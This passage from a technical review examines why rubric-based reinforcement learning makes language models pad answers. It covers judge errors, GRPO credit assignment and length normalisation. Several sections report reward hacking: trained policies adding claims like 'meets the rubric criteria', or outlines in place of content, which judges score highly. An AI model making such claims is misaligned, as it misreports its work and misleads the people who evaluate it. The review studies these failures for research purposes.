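A KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, and writing long answers is one way to do that. With the penalty at a quarter of its strongest setting, the policy trained on a weighted sum still wrote 12,300 characters per answer and scored 27.9 for appropriateness. Under the same penalty, the ProRubric policy wrote 4,900 characters and scored 48.0, with higher coverage as well. The weighted sum rewarded additions enough to outweigh the penalty.

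Pass/fail criteria are also a poor way to penalize excess. A criterion against padding subtracts its weight once, when the judge marks the answer as padded. After that, the policy can add another ten paragraphs with no further penalty. If every answer in a group fails the criterion, it doesn't affect their advantages and gives the policy no signal to prefer the least padded one. This may be why the added criteria shortened answers so little. To discourage each additional paragraph, the penalty would have to grow with the amount of excess.

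## The explanation from judges that credit mentions, length and claims of compliance

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, medical answers lengthened more under the weak judge than under the strong one, possibly because the weak judge gave extra text undeserved credit. If a sentence earns such credit, training will make it more common.

This explanation applies only when a language model does the grading. A program that counts uses of the word "interview" returns the same total whether or not the answer ends with a claim that the word appears often enough.

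### Credit for missing content

*MetaRubric* studies an error it calls vacuous credit, in which the judge passes a criterion even though the answer completely omits the required information or action. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to return for checkups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes it. Many of the false passes that Mahmoud and colleagues found were milder, because the answer met at least part of the criterion.

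The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and again with GPT-5.4-mini. Three stronger models graded the answers to held-out prompts, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed. In both runs the training reward rose while the stronger models' score fell, and vacuous credit persisted throughout. Each result comes from a single training run. Such training can still improve a policy by some measures. In the paper's main comparison, ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge raised the same model's accuracy score on the hardest HealthBench conversations from 4.24 to 7.15.

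To see what the judges were crediting, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each. The first copy kept the generic statements but nothing that could satisfy the criterion, and the second kept the required content without the generic statements. The table shows how often each judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Without the required content | Without the generic statements |
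|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The first column shows that most answers kept their credit after losing the content that should have earned it. The true rate for answers that deserved their credit is probably somewhat lower, because a lenient judge chose the 1,000 answers and some may never have had the content.

The second column is more informative about surplus text. Generic statements don't help to meet the criterion, so deleting them shouldn't reduce credit, but GPT-4o-mini's answers lost 6.9% of their credit and GPT-5.4-mini's lost 5.0%. Some of that loss is probably random, since judges sometimes change a verdict when asked the same question again. Generic text therefore seems to add little credit when the required content is present. It may add much more when the content is missing, but showing this would require a third copy with both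 kinds of text removed.

Vacuous credit can also change which answers GRPO reinforces. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The first is 0.1 above the average, so training makes it more likely. If 0.2 of its reward was vacuous, its correct reward is 0.4, which is below the corrected average of 0.45, so training should make it less likely.

That error doesn't necessarily favour longer answers. If an answer gets the same credit with or without a required action, leaving the action out doesn't lower the policy's reward. The error produces extra text only when other material, such as a vague caution or a mention of the topic, prompts the judge to give the credit.

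### Announcing success

A policy's answers can also include claims of success, which the judge then reads. In *AdvancedIF*, an early report of this from Meta, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, with a reward of 1 if the judge marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise. In early runs, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The researchers trained a better judge and added a criterion against "very verbose self-evaluation" to every rubric. They say this fully solved the problem, but they give examples instead of counts, so we don't know how common the remarks were or how much reward they earned.

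Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured both in *OPD Before RL*. They compared two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning on science questions. In the first, a larger model saw the rubric, was told to maximise its score, and wrote answers for the small model to imitate. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. After either preparation, the small model was trained on rubric rewards, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

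After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers (75.2%) from the imitation-trained policy as claiming correctness or compliance. One of these answers was supposed to derive a formula from statistical physics. The passage quoted from it describes a derivation without giving one, and claims that the answer is at least 7,000 words long and "meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave the answer full marks. The other policy's answer to the same question contained formulas and scored 0.648.

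The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers. They told it not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it passed. They then removed credit where, for example, the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

| Grading | Mean score of all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| After regrading | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

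The unflagged answers kept their original scores, so the flagged ones lost about 0.57 on average. The judge could therefore detect most of the missing content once its instructions specified what to ignore.

For the policy prepared by on-policy distillation, the same procedure lowered the mean only from 0.894 to 0.889. The search flagged just 1.7% of that policy's answers, so regrading could have lowered its mean by at most 0.017. The small drop confirms that its answers seldom contained such claims, but it doesn't show how answers without them would score under the stricter instructions.

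A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied similarly strict instructions to every answer on a fixed set of held-out questions. The two approaches scored much closer together in this test, at 0.682 and 0.735 for a three-billion-parameter model and 0.815 and 0.829 for a seven-billion-parameter model. The drop from 0.830 to 0.404 therefore doesn't hold for imitation-trained policies in general.

Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the larger model's answers contained some claims of compliance alongside real content, that the small model learned to write both, and that the judge then rewarded the claims. The policy still exploited the judge in a run without the instruction to maximise the score, where it began to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote instructions to "provide a quantitative example" and "discuss the performance implications",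 and scored 30 out of 30. By step 896, a rule for detecting at least five such bullet points flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Such credit also weakens the training signal. At step 600 of the first run, all eight answers got full marks in 41.2% of groups. In those groups, the rubric rewarded an answer that only claimed to include a derivation as much as one that included it.

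### Closing remarks that break the rules

*OPD Before RL* mostly shows claims of compliance that replace content, while *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* describes claims added to answers that might otherwise have passed. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several judges. Two of these, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, read answers and compare them in pairs. The paper's own judge, ReVeR, grades one answer at a time and can run a program to check things such as word counts. The table compares the policies after GRPO, with two versions of ReVeR in the last column. MulDimIF is another test of instruction following.

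| | Before training | Rubric-RM | Rubric-ARM | ReVeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval answers ending in a summary or self-assessment (of 541) | 10 | 17 | 133 | 15–23 |
| Of these, explicit claims of compliance | 1 | 1 | 56 | 2 |
| IFEval answers opening with a bold line or heading | 17 | 58 | 117 | 39–43 |
| MulDimIF answers stating compliance (of 1,200) | 14 | 47 | 228 | 20–25 |
| MulDimIF capitalization constraints failed | 4% | 34% | 63% | 4–7% |
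| IFEval prompts fully met, strict scoring | 72.1% | 75.0% | 63.4% | 76.0% |
| IFEval prompts fully met, loose scoring | 74.5% | 78.6% | 75.4% | 79.1–79.7% |

Loose scoring also tests the answer without its first line, without its last line and without bold or italic marks. It raises the Rubric-ARM policy's score by 12.0 points, compared with 2.4 for the model before training. The policy does slightly better than the untrained model under loose scoring but much worse under strict scoring, so the material around the answer caused the decline. For instance, if a user asks for an answer entirely in lowercase, a closing sentence that starts with a capital letter breaks the rule even if the rest of the answer follows it.

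Such a sentence makes an otherwise passing response deserve to fail, so adding it would be a very poor hedge. It can earn reward only if the judge overlooks the broken rule. Judges that rely on reading do overlook broken rules. In one comparison, an instruction required the letter "p" at least fifteen times. Rubric-ARM ranked an answer with thirteen above an answer with sixteen, in both orders of presentation and on all three attempts.

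On Arena-Hard, a test in which a different judge model compares answers to difficult requests, the Rubric-ARM policy also outscored the untrained model, by 9.1 points. The gain shrank to 2.5 points after a statistical adjustment for style, so most of it came from presentation.

Self-assessment can't fully explain the capitalization failures, because the Rubric-RM policy rarely assessed itself and still failed 34% of those constraints. Headings may account for some of its failures, or it may have stopped following capitalization rules that the judge didn't check. The researchers also didn't delete the closing remarks and have Rubric-ARM compare the answers again. They call the pattern "consistent with reward hacking", which is fair because the counts show that the remarks became more common under this reward, but not that they increased it.

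### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, researchers can't easily tell which of a judge's many preferences the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known preference. Their method, CHERRL, gives each answer a normal rubric score and has a second judge look for one chosen feature. The reward is

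$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main runs. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format. None of them raises the clean score by design, so any addition that serves only to show the feature is surplus text with a guaranteed payment. The clean score still comes from a language model and may have biases of its own.

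The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They defined the start of exploitation as the first step at which the biased reward clearly exceeded the clean one and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps by dividing the odds that a good answer has the feature by the odds that a poor answer has it. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones.

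| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |

Features that accompanied good answers spread early, while self-praise, which accompanied poor ones, took hundreds of steps to spread. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces features that accompany good answers even before the bonus has much effect. This is the hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues described, and the bonus then rewards the features directly. Six runs are too few to confirm this explanation, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how often a feature occurs. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect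 that rarity is why the policy never exploited the bonus for blessings on VerInstruct or for format on HealthBench.

Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread quickly. The exception was the rigid format, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time even when told to, while it could produce each of the other features at least 95% of the time. This suggests that judges' biases mainly lead models to add extra material that is easy to write, such as a sentence of praise or a stock phrase.

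The bonus for self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the clean reward and 36.1 after training with the bonus. On IFBench, the corresponding scores for VerInstruct training were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. Yet the VerInstruct policy trained with the bonus scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained without it, 10.5 against 8.5. A general comparison of answers can therefore miss a problem that a more specific test detects.

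CHERRL shows that a biased judge is enough to produce surplus text, but the planted bias is large. The bonus was 0.5, equal to the clean score that a task had to exceed for the researchers to count it as done. Runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 gave the same general pattern, but a policy might take far longer to exploit a preference of a few hundredths. The bonus is also given only once per answer, so it can explain why a policy starts to praise itself, but a second sentence of praise adds nothing to the score unless the second judge missed the first.

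### Whether length still pays

The simplest explanation for surplus text would be that graders prefer long answers in general, and they used to. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language-model judges preferred longer answers more strongly than people did. Reward models, which give an answer one overall score learned from people's choices, also preferred longer answers.

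Newer judges have largely lost the bias toward longer answers, and some have the opposite bias. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, one clearer than the other, and padded one of the two with redundant phrases. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padding, while all five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized it. When the clearer answer was padded, the newer judges' verdicts changed over five percentage points more often than by chance. The instructions told the judges to ignore length, which may have made them more sensitive to it.

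Other measurements of length bias vary. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a bias of at most 0.010 in 21 judges on a standard set of chat questions, but cautions that this may not hold for other tasks. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that when the longer answer added only filler, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). Two Gemini models and Llama clearly preferred the longer one (+0.24 to +0.44), so a developer who trains with one of them as the judge could still be rewarding filler.

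These tests compare two answers, whereas a rubric judge usually checks one answer against specific criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher with all six judges, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. However, one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as another's and scored about the same on average (0.868 against 0.875). The paper concludes that answers covering more criteria tend to be longer, and that judges reward the coverage rather than the length. The comparison involves only two models, so a preference for length could have made up for weaker content in the longer answers. Those answers were also only about 520 characters long, far shorter than the medical answers that rubric training produces.

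*PerceptionRubrics* (2026) found almost no correlation between the length of image descriptions and their rubric scores (−0.079 for one model and 0.172 for another). In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), language models gave essays lower marks than human raters did, and their errors came mainly from strictness rather than from rewarding length.

The clearest exception is in *Beyond Recall* (2026), which tested how well models predict a particular person's responses. When a model had no information about the person, it filled its answers with hedges, loosely related facts and offers to clarify. Longer answers scored higher in these cases, with a correlation of 0.60 between length and score. The paper suggests that judges may have mistaken length for effort. A policy in training is often in a similar position, since it can't see the rubric and may not know the required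 fact.

These results suggest that undeserved credit for related content matters more than length itself. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had the largest length bias of the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, but it was only 0.010. The same model kept crediting criteria after the required content was gone, and it was the weak judge under which Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers lengthened most. Longer answers probably did well there because they mentioned more things that the judge could mistake for the required ones.

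Surplus citations may not help an answer either. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to one answer in each pair and gave the pairs to eight decision models, which return probabilities instead of written verdicts. The median model's accuracy fell from 66% to 41% when the citation was on the better answer, and rose to 81% when it was on the worse one. The 2026 language-model judges also changed verdicts when the better answer had the citation. Some of the invented citations were implausible, so a judge could reasonably distrust them. Judges might respond differently to real but redundant sources.

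### When a false pass involves overshooting

One objection to using this evidence is that a false pass isn't overshooting. An answer that claims to contain a derivation but has none hasn't done more than the criterion asks. The most striking results above, including the fall from 0.830 to 0.404, are therefore mainly evidence of false passes.

When several criteria apply to the same text, it can overshoot one and earn a false pass on another. Suppose an answer about ibuprofen already names bleeding as the danger and then adds a vague caution about "serious internal complications". For the bleeding criterion, the caution is overshooting. If the judge also accepts it for a separate criterion that requires a warning about stomach ulcers, it earns a false pass. Deleting the caution would then lower the reward without changing any correct verdict.

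Claims of compliance work this way almost by definition, because a sentence such as "this answer meets all the requirements" refers to every criterion at once. For those the answer meets, it is surplus. For the others, it may persuade the judge. If $u$ is the share of the rubric's weight that the answer misses, and the claim gives each missed criterion a chance $f$ of a false pass, the claim raises the expected reward by

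$$\Delta r=fu$$

With ten criteria of equal weight and $f=0.3$, the claim raises the expected reward by 0.06 for an answer that misses two criteria, by 0.03 for one that misses one, and not at all for one that meets them all. Under the all-or-nothing reward that He and colleagues used, the claim adds 0.3 for an answer that misses one criterion, ten times as much as under the weighted sum. For an answer that misses two, it adds 0.09 if the judge's errors are independent.

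A policy that can't see the rubric often can't tell whether its answer already meets every criterion. If claims of compliance raise the reward when an answer falls short, the policy may make them on every prompt, including those where nothing is missing. False passes on difficult prompts would then cause overshooting on easy ones. Researchers could test this by deleting the closing claims from finished answers and having the training judge grade the answers again. Suppose the reward fell only for answers that missed a criterion, but claims were just as common in answers that missed none. The judge's errors would then explain the habit even in answers where it doesn't raise the reward.

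## The explanation from how the training algorithm assigns credit

A policy may keep claiming compliance in answers that already meet every criterion, where the claim doesn't raise the reward. GRPO allows this because it turns the grader's verdicts on an answer into a single advantage and applies it to the whole text. On this explanation, surplus text is a by-product of training. Training can reinforce it if it tends to occur in answers that pass for other reasons, even if it doesn't insure against a failure or mislead a judge.

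### One advantage for every token

Suppose an answer passes because it names bleeding as the danger, and also ends with a reminder that everyone's health is different. GRPO gives the reminder the same positive advantage as the warning. Proximal Policy Optimization can in principle avoid this because its second network can estimate the expected reward partway through an answer, which lets the algorithm give different tokens different credit.

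Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* that uniform credit also reinforces wrong steps in answers that reach the right result. Their remedy reduces the positive credit for tokens to which the policy assigned low probability, on the theory that such tokens are more often errors. It improved on GRPO-style methods with four models and eight reasoning tests, and made long training runs more stable.

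This is evidence that training sometimes credits the wrong text in passing answers. But the remedy would probably do little about surplus, because stock disclaimers are among the most predictable things a model writes. After "please consult", for example, the policy assigns high probability to the words that usually follow.

### Why shared text gets no net credit

The main objection to this explanation is that failing answers also contain surplus text, and GRPO penalizes it there. In the earlier group of eight, seven answers pass with an advantage of +0.38 each and one fails with −2.65. If all eight end with the same reminder, the seven positive advantages add up to +2.65 and the negative one cancels them exactly.

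Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, put this in general form. If $m_i$ is the amount of some kind of text in answer $i$ and $\bar m$ is the group's average amount, the net credit for that text is

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i m_i=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,(m_i-\bar m)$$

The two sums are equal because the advantages in a group add up to zero. $S$ is proportional to the covariance between the advantage and the amount of text. The table applies the formula to the reminder.

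| Answers that contain the reminder | Net credit |
|---|---|
| All eight | 0 |
| All seven passing answers | +2.65 |
| Four passing answers | +1.51 |
| Four passing answers and the failing one | −1.13 |

In the last row, four of the five answers with the reminder pass, yet training still makes the reminder less likely because it occurs in only four of the seven passing answers but in the one failing answer. Training makes text more likely if it is more common in passing answers than in failing ones, and less likely if it is less common, even when most of the answers containing it pass.

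Cheng and colleagues also looked for this effect in real training runs on mathematics. They measured how each token's probability changed after an update, and for nearly half of the tokens it moved in the opposite direction from the answer's advantage. The share of tokens whose probability rose was similar in passing and failing answers. This pattern largely disappeared when they trained on passing answers alone.

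Their explanation is that a token's probability also depends on the credit that other tokens receive, mainly other uses of the same token in similar contexts. The strength of the interaction between two uses is roughly proportional to

$$(1-\pi_j)(1-\pi_k)$$

where $\pi_j$ and $\pi_k$ are the probabilities that the policy gave the token in the two places. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25. If both are 0.99, it is 0.0001. To test this, Cheng and colleagues removed selected tokens from an update and measured the effect on another token. Identical tokens that the policy had been unsure of had raised the other token's probability in about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for tokens chosen at random.

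Credit for a stock disclaimer therefore matters mostly at its first word or two, where the policy might still have ended the answer. Once the disclaimer has begun, the rest of the sentence is nearly certain, so credit there changes little.

The cancellation also seems to make training more accurate. Training on passing answers alone increased the probability of formatting and template tokens most, and these occur in almost every answer. When training also included failing answers, the largest increases shifted towards words that express the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues had the policy finish answers from many intermediate points to estimate how much each token improved the chance of success. The tokens that training made more likely had higher estimates than those it made less likely, even when they came from failing answers.

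This is a serious problem for the simple version of the explanation, in which everything in a passing answer becomes more common. The experiments concerned mathematics, though, and a disclaimer is harder to cancel than a formatting mark because its wording varies. Disclaimers in passing and failing answers may therefore share only some of their tokens.

Cancellation can also be incomplete within a single update, because a training program may split a group's answers among several small batches. If one batch contains four of the passing answers, it pushes the shared reminder up by 1.51. The other batch, with three passing answers and the failure, pushes it down by the same amount, but by then the policy has changed, and the algorithm's limits on updates may block part of this second push. Cheng and colleagues improved training at several model sizes by keeping each prompt's answers together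 and balancing passes against failures in every update.

### How useless text can still spread

Text that has no effect on the verdict can still spread by hitchhiking, as described earlier. Suppose half of a policy's answers are thorough and half are hasty. The thorough ones pass 95% of the time and 60% of them contain the reminder, while the hasty ones pass 70% of the time and 20% contain it. The reminder then appears in 43% of passing answers and 26% of failing ones, even though deleting it would never change a verdict.

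Soubki and colleagues compare hitchhiking with a breeding experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev selected silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations their descendants also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

However, hitchhiking alone can raise the reminder's frequency only to its initial rate among thorough answers. If training made every answer thorough, the reminder would rise from 40% of answers to 60%. It would rise further only if thorough answers with the reminder passed more often than those without it, or if the policy learned a more general habit, such as adding cautions wherever they fit. Hitchhiking therefore more easily explains why a single reminder becomes common than why answers contain five.

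Useless text can also spread by chance. If half of the answers contain the reminder regardless of quality, its expected credit is zero, but in any one group with seven passes the credit is typically about 1.4 above or below zero. Averaging over 64 such groups reduces this error to about 0.18. Large batches remove much of the noise, but the remaining errors can accumulate over thousands of updates.

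In population genetics, a variant that has no effect on survival and starts in 5% of a population has a 5% chance of eventually spreading to all of it, and otherwise it dies out. If the same held in training, most rare and useless habits would vanish and a few would become universal, which would help explain why models' habits can look arbitrary. But the comparison is loose, and a training run may end long before a habit has either spread or vanished.

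Luck especially affects rare phrases. When seven-eighths of answers pass, a phrase that has occurred in five answers has a 51% chance of having occurred only in passing ones, in which case training has only reinforced it. This advantage tends to correct itself, because as the phrase becomes more common it also begins to occur in failing answers, where training discourages each use much more strongly than it reinforces a use in a passing answer.

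In Soubki and colleagues' experiment with suggested answers, much depended on the particular run. They repeated the training three times in each condition, with different random seeds. Two of the three policies ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test when the suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time, and only one did when they were right 50% of the time.

When suggestions during training were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, wrong suggestions had almost no influence by the end of training. The questions had four options, so a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. Policies therefore learned to follow suggestions only where doing so could earn reward during training. This makes the habit more a shortcut than a pure by-product, but whether a policy adopted it still depended on chance.

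### Pressure that weakens but never reverses

A group provides a training signal only if its answers receive different rewards. For a single pass/fail criterion that a policy meets with probability $q$, the share of groups of $G$ with mixed verdicts is

$$1-q^G-(1-q)^G$$

| Pass rate | Mixed groups of eight | Mixed groups of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 90.0% | 99.0% |
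| 0.9 | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

When the criterion is "at least five uses" and a program counts them, every failing answer has four uses or fewer and every passing answer has five or more. Each group that contains both passing and failing answers therefore pushes the count up. These pushes become rare as the policy improves, but nothing pushes the count back down.

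The pressure could still be too weak to produce a large surplus. In the earlier random model of word counts, if a policy averages five uses, its passing answers average 6.6. If training removed the failures and kept the passing answers in the same proportions, the average would rise only to 6.6. To reach twelve or twenty, the policy must learn from these comparisons to use the word more often in general. That may well happen, because the same parameters produce all the answers, but the credit calculation doesn't guarantee it.

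Two common practices keep the pressure high late in training. Some developers discard groups whose answers all pass or all fail and sample more, as Deng and colleagues did. At a pass rate of 0.99 and eight answers per group, they must sample about thirteen groups to find each one with both passes and failures, but every group in the update then provides a signal. Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a similar effect because it enlarges the push from a single failure.

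A rubric also keeps providing a training signal for longer than a single criterion does. If a rubric has 25 equally weighted criteria and the policy meets each one independently 99% of the time, all eight answers in a group are perfect only 13% of the time. About 87% of groups therefore still provide a signal, compared with 7.7% for a single criterion. The size of the difference between scores also hardly matters, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. If seven answers score 1 and the eighth scores 0.96, their normalized scores are +0.38 and −2.65, the same as if the eighth had scored 0. A policy that already meets nearly every criterion is therefore still trained strongly against minor omissions, and any extra text that tends to appear in more complete answers can keep becoming more common.

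In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked internal activity in a model as it trained on school mathematics. They chose fifteen features, or recurring patterns of activity, including five that accompanied correct answers most strongly and five that accompanied wrong ones. Over twenty updates, the first five generally rose and the second five generally fell, but most of the change came in the first three to five updates, while accuracy continued to improve afterward. A trait's early link with success can evidently weaken long before training ends, so a steady rise in surplus text over hundreds of updates would need a link that lasts longer.

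### Dividing by the length of the answer

The original version of GRPO has another quirk that affects length. It divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it, so the push on a single token is

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain, this treats passing and failing answers differently. A passing answer of 200 tokens with an advantage of +0.38 gets a push of 0.0019 per token, while one of 800 tokens gets a quarter of that. Among passing answers, the short ones gain more. A failing answer of 200 tokens gets −0.0132 per token and one of 800 tokens gets −0.0033, so among failing answers the long ones lose less.

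The paper was partly a response to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose answers grew steadily longer during training. Many people took this growth as a sign of more sophisticated reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the division by length may also have contributed. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. In their experiments, it maintained reasoning performance while preventing incorrect answers from growing ever longer.

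*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers compared the value of training on passing and on failing answers, then repeated the comparison with the corrected version of GRPO. The ranking stayed the same, so the length bias had not caused it.

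The bias explains overshooting poorly, because it favours short answers among those that pass. If one passing answer has a single disclaimer and another is twice as long because it repeats disclaimers, the first gets twice the push per token. The bias also doesn't automatically lengthen answers overall. If four answers pass and four fail, and each set has two short answers and two long ones, the pushes on the long answers cancel, and so do the pushes on the short ones. The bias changes the average length only if length is related to passing, or if the policy learns to write differently on prompts where it is likely to fail.

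Dividing by length can, however, upset the cancellation of shared text. If all eight answers contain the reminder, its net push per token is now

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

With seven passing answers of 400 tokens and a failing answer of 800, the total is +0.0033, so the reminder becomes more likely even though every answer contains it. If the failing answer has only 200 tokens, the total is −0.0066. Training therefore reinforces surplus text shared by all the answers when the failing ones are longer than the passing ones. This can happen in mathematics when a model keeps struggling with a problem. In rubric training, failing answers tend to be shorter than passing ones. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, longer answers met more presence criteria. If that also holds within groups, dividing by length should have slightly restrained surplus text in those runs.

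Whether a current training run has this bias depends on its code. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular open-source versions of Proximal Policy Optimization, although the method's published formula doesn't include it. The version of GRPO that Cheng and colleagues analyse divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight regardless of its answer's length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, still recommends Dr. GRPO for runs in which answers grow longer without becoming more accurate, so the problem persists. The correction also removes the original formula's mild preference for shorter passing answers.

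### Habits that have outlived their use

Some text may help an answer pass early in training and become useless later. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for approving or rejecting loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving applicants of a particular nationality. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision. After training, the researchers made it decide without writing out its reasoning, and most decisions stayed the same. Accuracy fell slightly, perhaps because the model had never had to answer that way in training.

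By then the reasoning was largely vestigial. Training had reinforced it while it accompanied correct decisions, and once the model could decide without it, the reward did not favour leaving it out. Depending on the hidden rule, the model mentioned the relevant fact more or less often than before training. For instance, if the rule is to approve only applicants with a negative income, a model that discusses income will usually draw the sensible conclusion, which is wrong under this rule. Reasoning that ignores income therefore accompanies correct decisions more often, even though income decides every case.

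The same could happen with disclaimers. Early in training, a policy may often fail to name bleeding in the body of its answer, so a closing caution that names it raises the pass rate. The policy later learns to name bleeding in the first paragraph of every answer. The closing caution is then no longer needed, but all eight answers in a group contain it, so its net credit is zero. This cancellation keeps training from adding to shared text, and also from removing it. To remove the caution, training would need some answers without it and a reward that favours those answers.

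*Backtracking is Decorative* (ICML 2026) examines a habit that looks much more useful. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Actually" and try another approach. Removing the internal signal that leads to these interruptions roughly halved backtracking without changing how often the models reached the right answer. The result held for several model families, in mathematics and other kinds of reasoning.

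In the one model the researchers studied in detail, three of the four parts of the mechanism existed before reinforcement learning. One detects a possible turning point, one evaluates whether the reasoning is going well, and one produces the interrupting word. Reinforcement learning added the fourth, which combines the first two. It therefore seems to have made the model use an existing habit more, which fits the general point that training needs variation to work on.

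About half of the backtracking remained, and it may have been the useful half. Average accuracy could also have stayed the same because backtracking helped in some cases and hurt in others. Still, the experiment rules out the assumption that a behaviour must improve answers because training made it common. It doesn't establish that uniform credit made backtracking common. It also doesn't directly concern finished answers, where extra text takes the reader's time as well as computation.

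### A word that spread beyond its reward

The calculations so far treat each prompt separately, but every update changes parameters that the policy uses for all prompts, so a habit can spread to prompts where it was never rewarded. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

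Generic surplus text has this kind of reach. A fact about blood thinners can accompany success on only a few prompts, while "consult a professional" can do so on thousands, all of which reinforce the same phrase. If the prediction holds, training on a wide range of medical questions should spread stock cautions faster than specific ones. The framework was developed with more serious traits in mind, such as seeking reward for its own sake, but the reasoning about reach also applies to disclaimers.

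OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a habit that spread in this way, in which the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4 and was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality setting. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

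OpenAI then compared answers that used the creature words with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. That reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but as the words became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without the instructions.

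Reused data made the problem worse. Developers often train new models on earlier models' answers, and the new models learn whatever habits those answers contain, including those that only an earlier reward favoured. Many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were overused, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

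GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy setting, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had already withdrawn the setting, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress the habit.

This case supports both the judge explanation and the credit assignment explanation. The original increase came from a reward that scored creature metaphors highly, while the spread to other prompts came from the way training generalises. OpenAI doesn't report replacing the creatures with ordinary words and scoring the same answers again, so the creature words may have raised the scores directly, or training may have reinforced them because they appeared in answers that were more playful in other ways.

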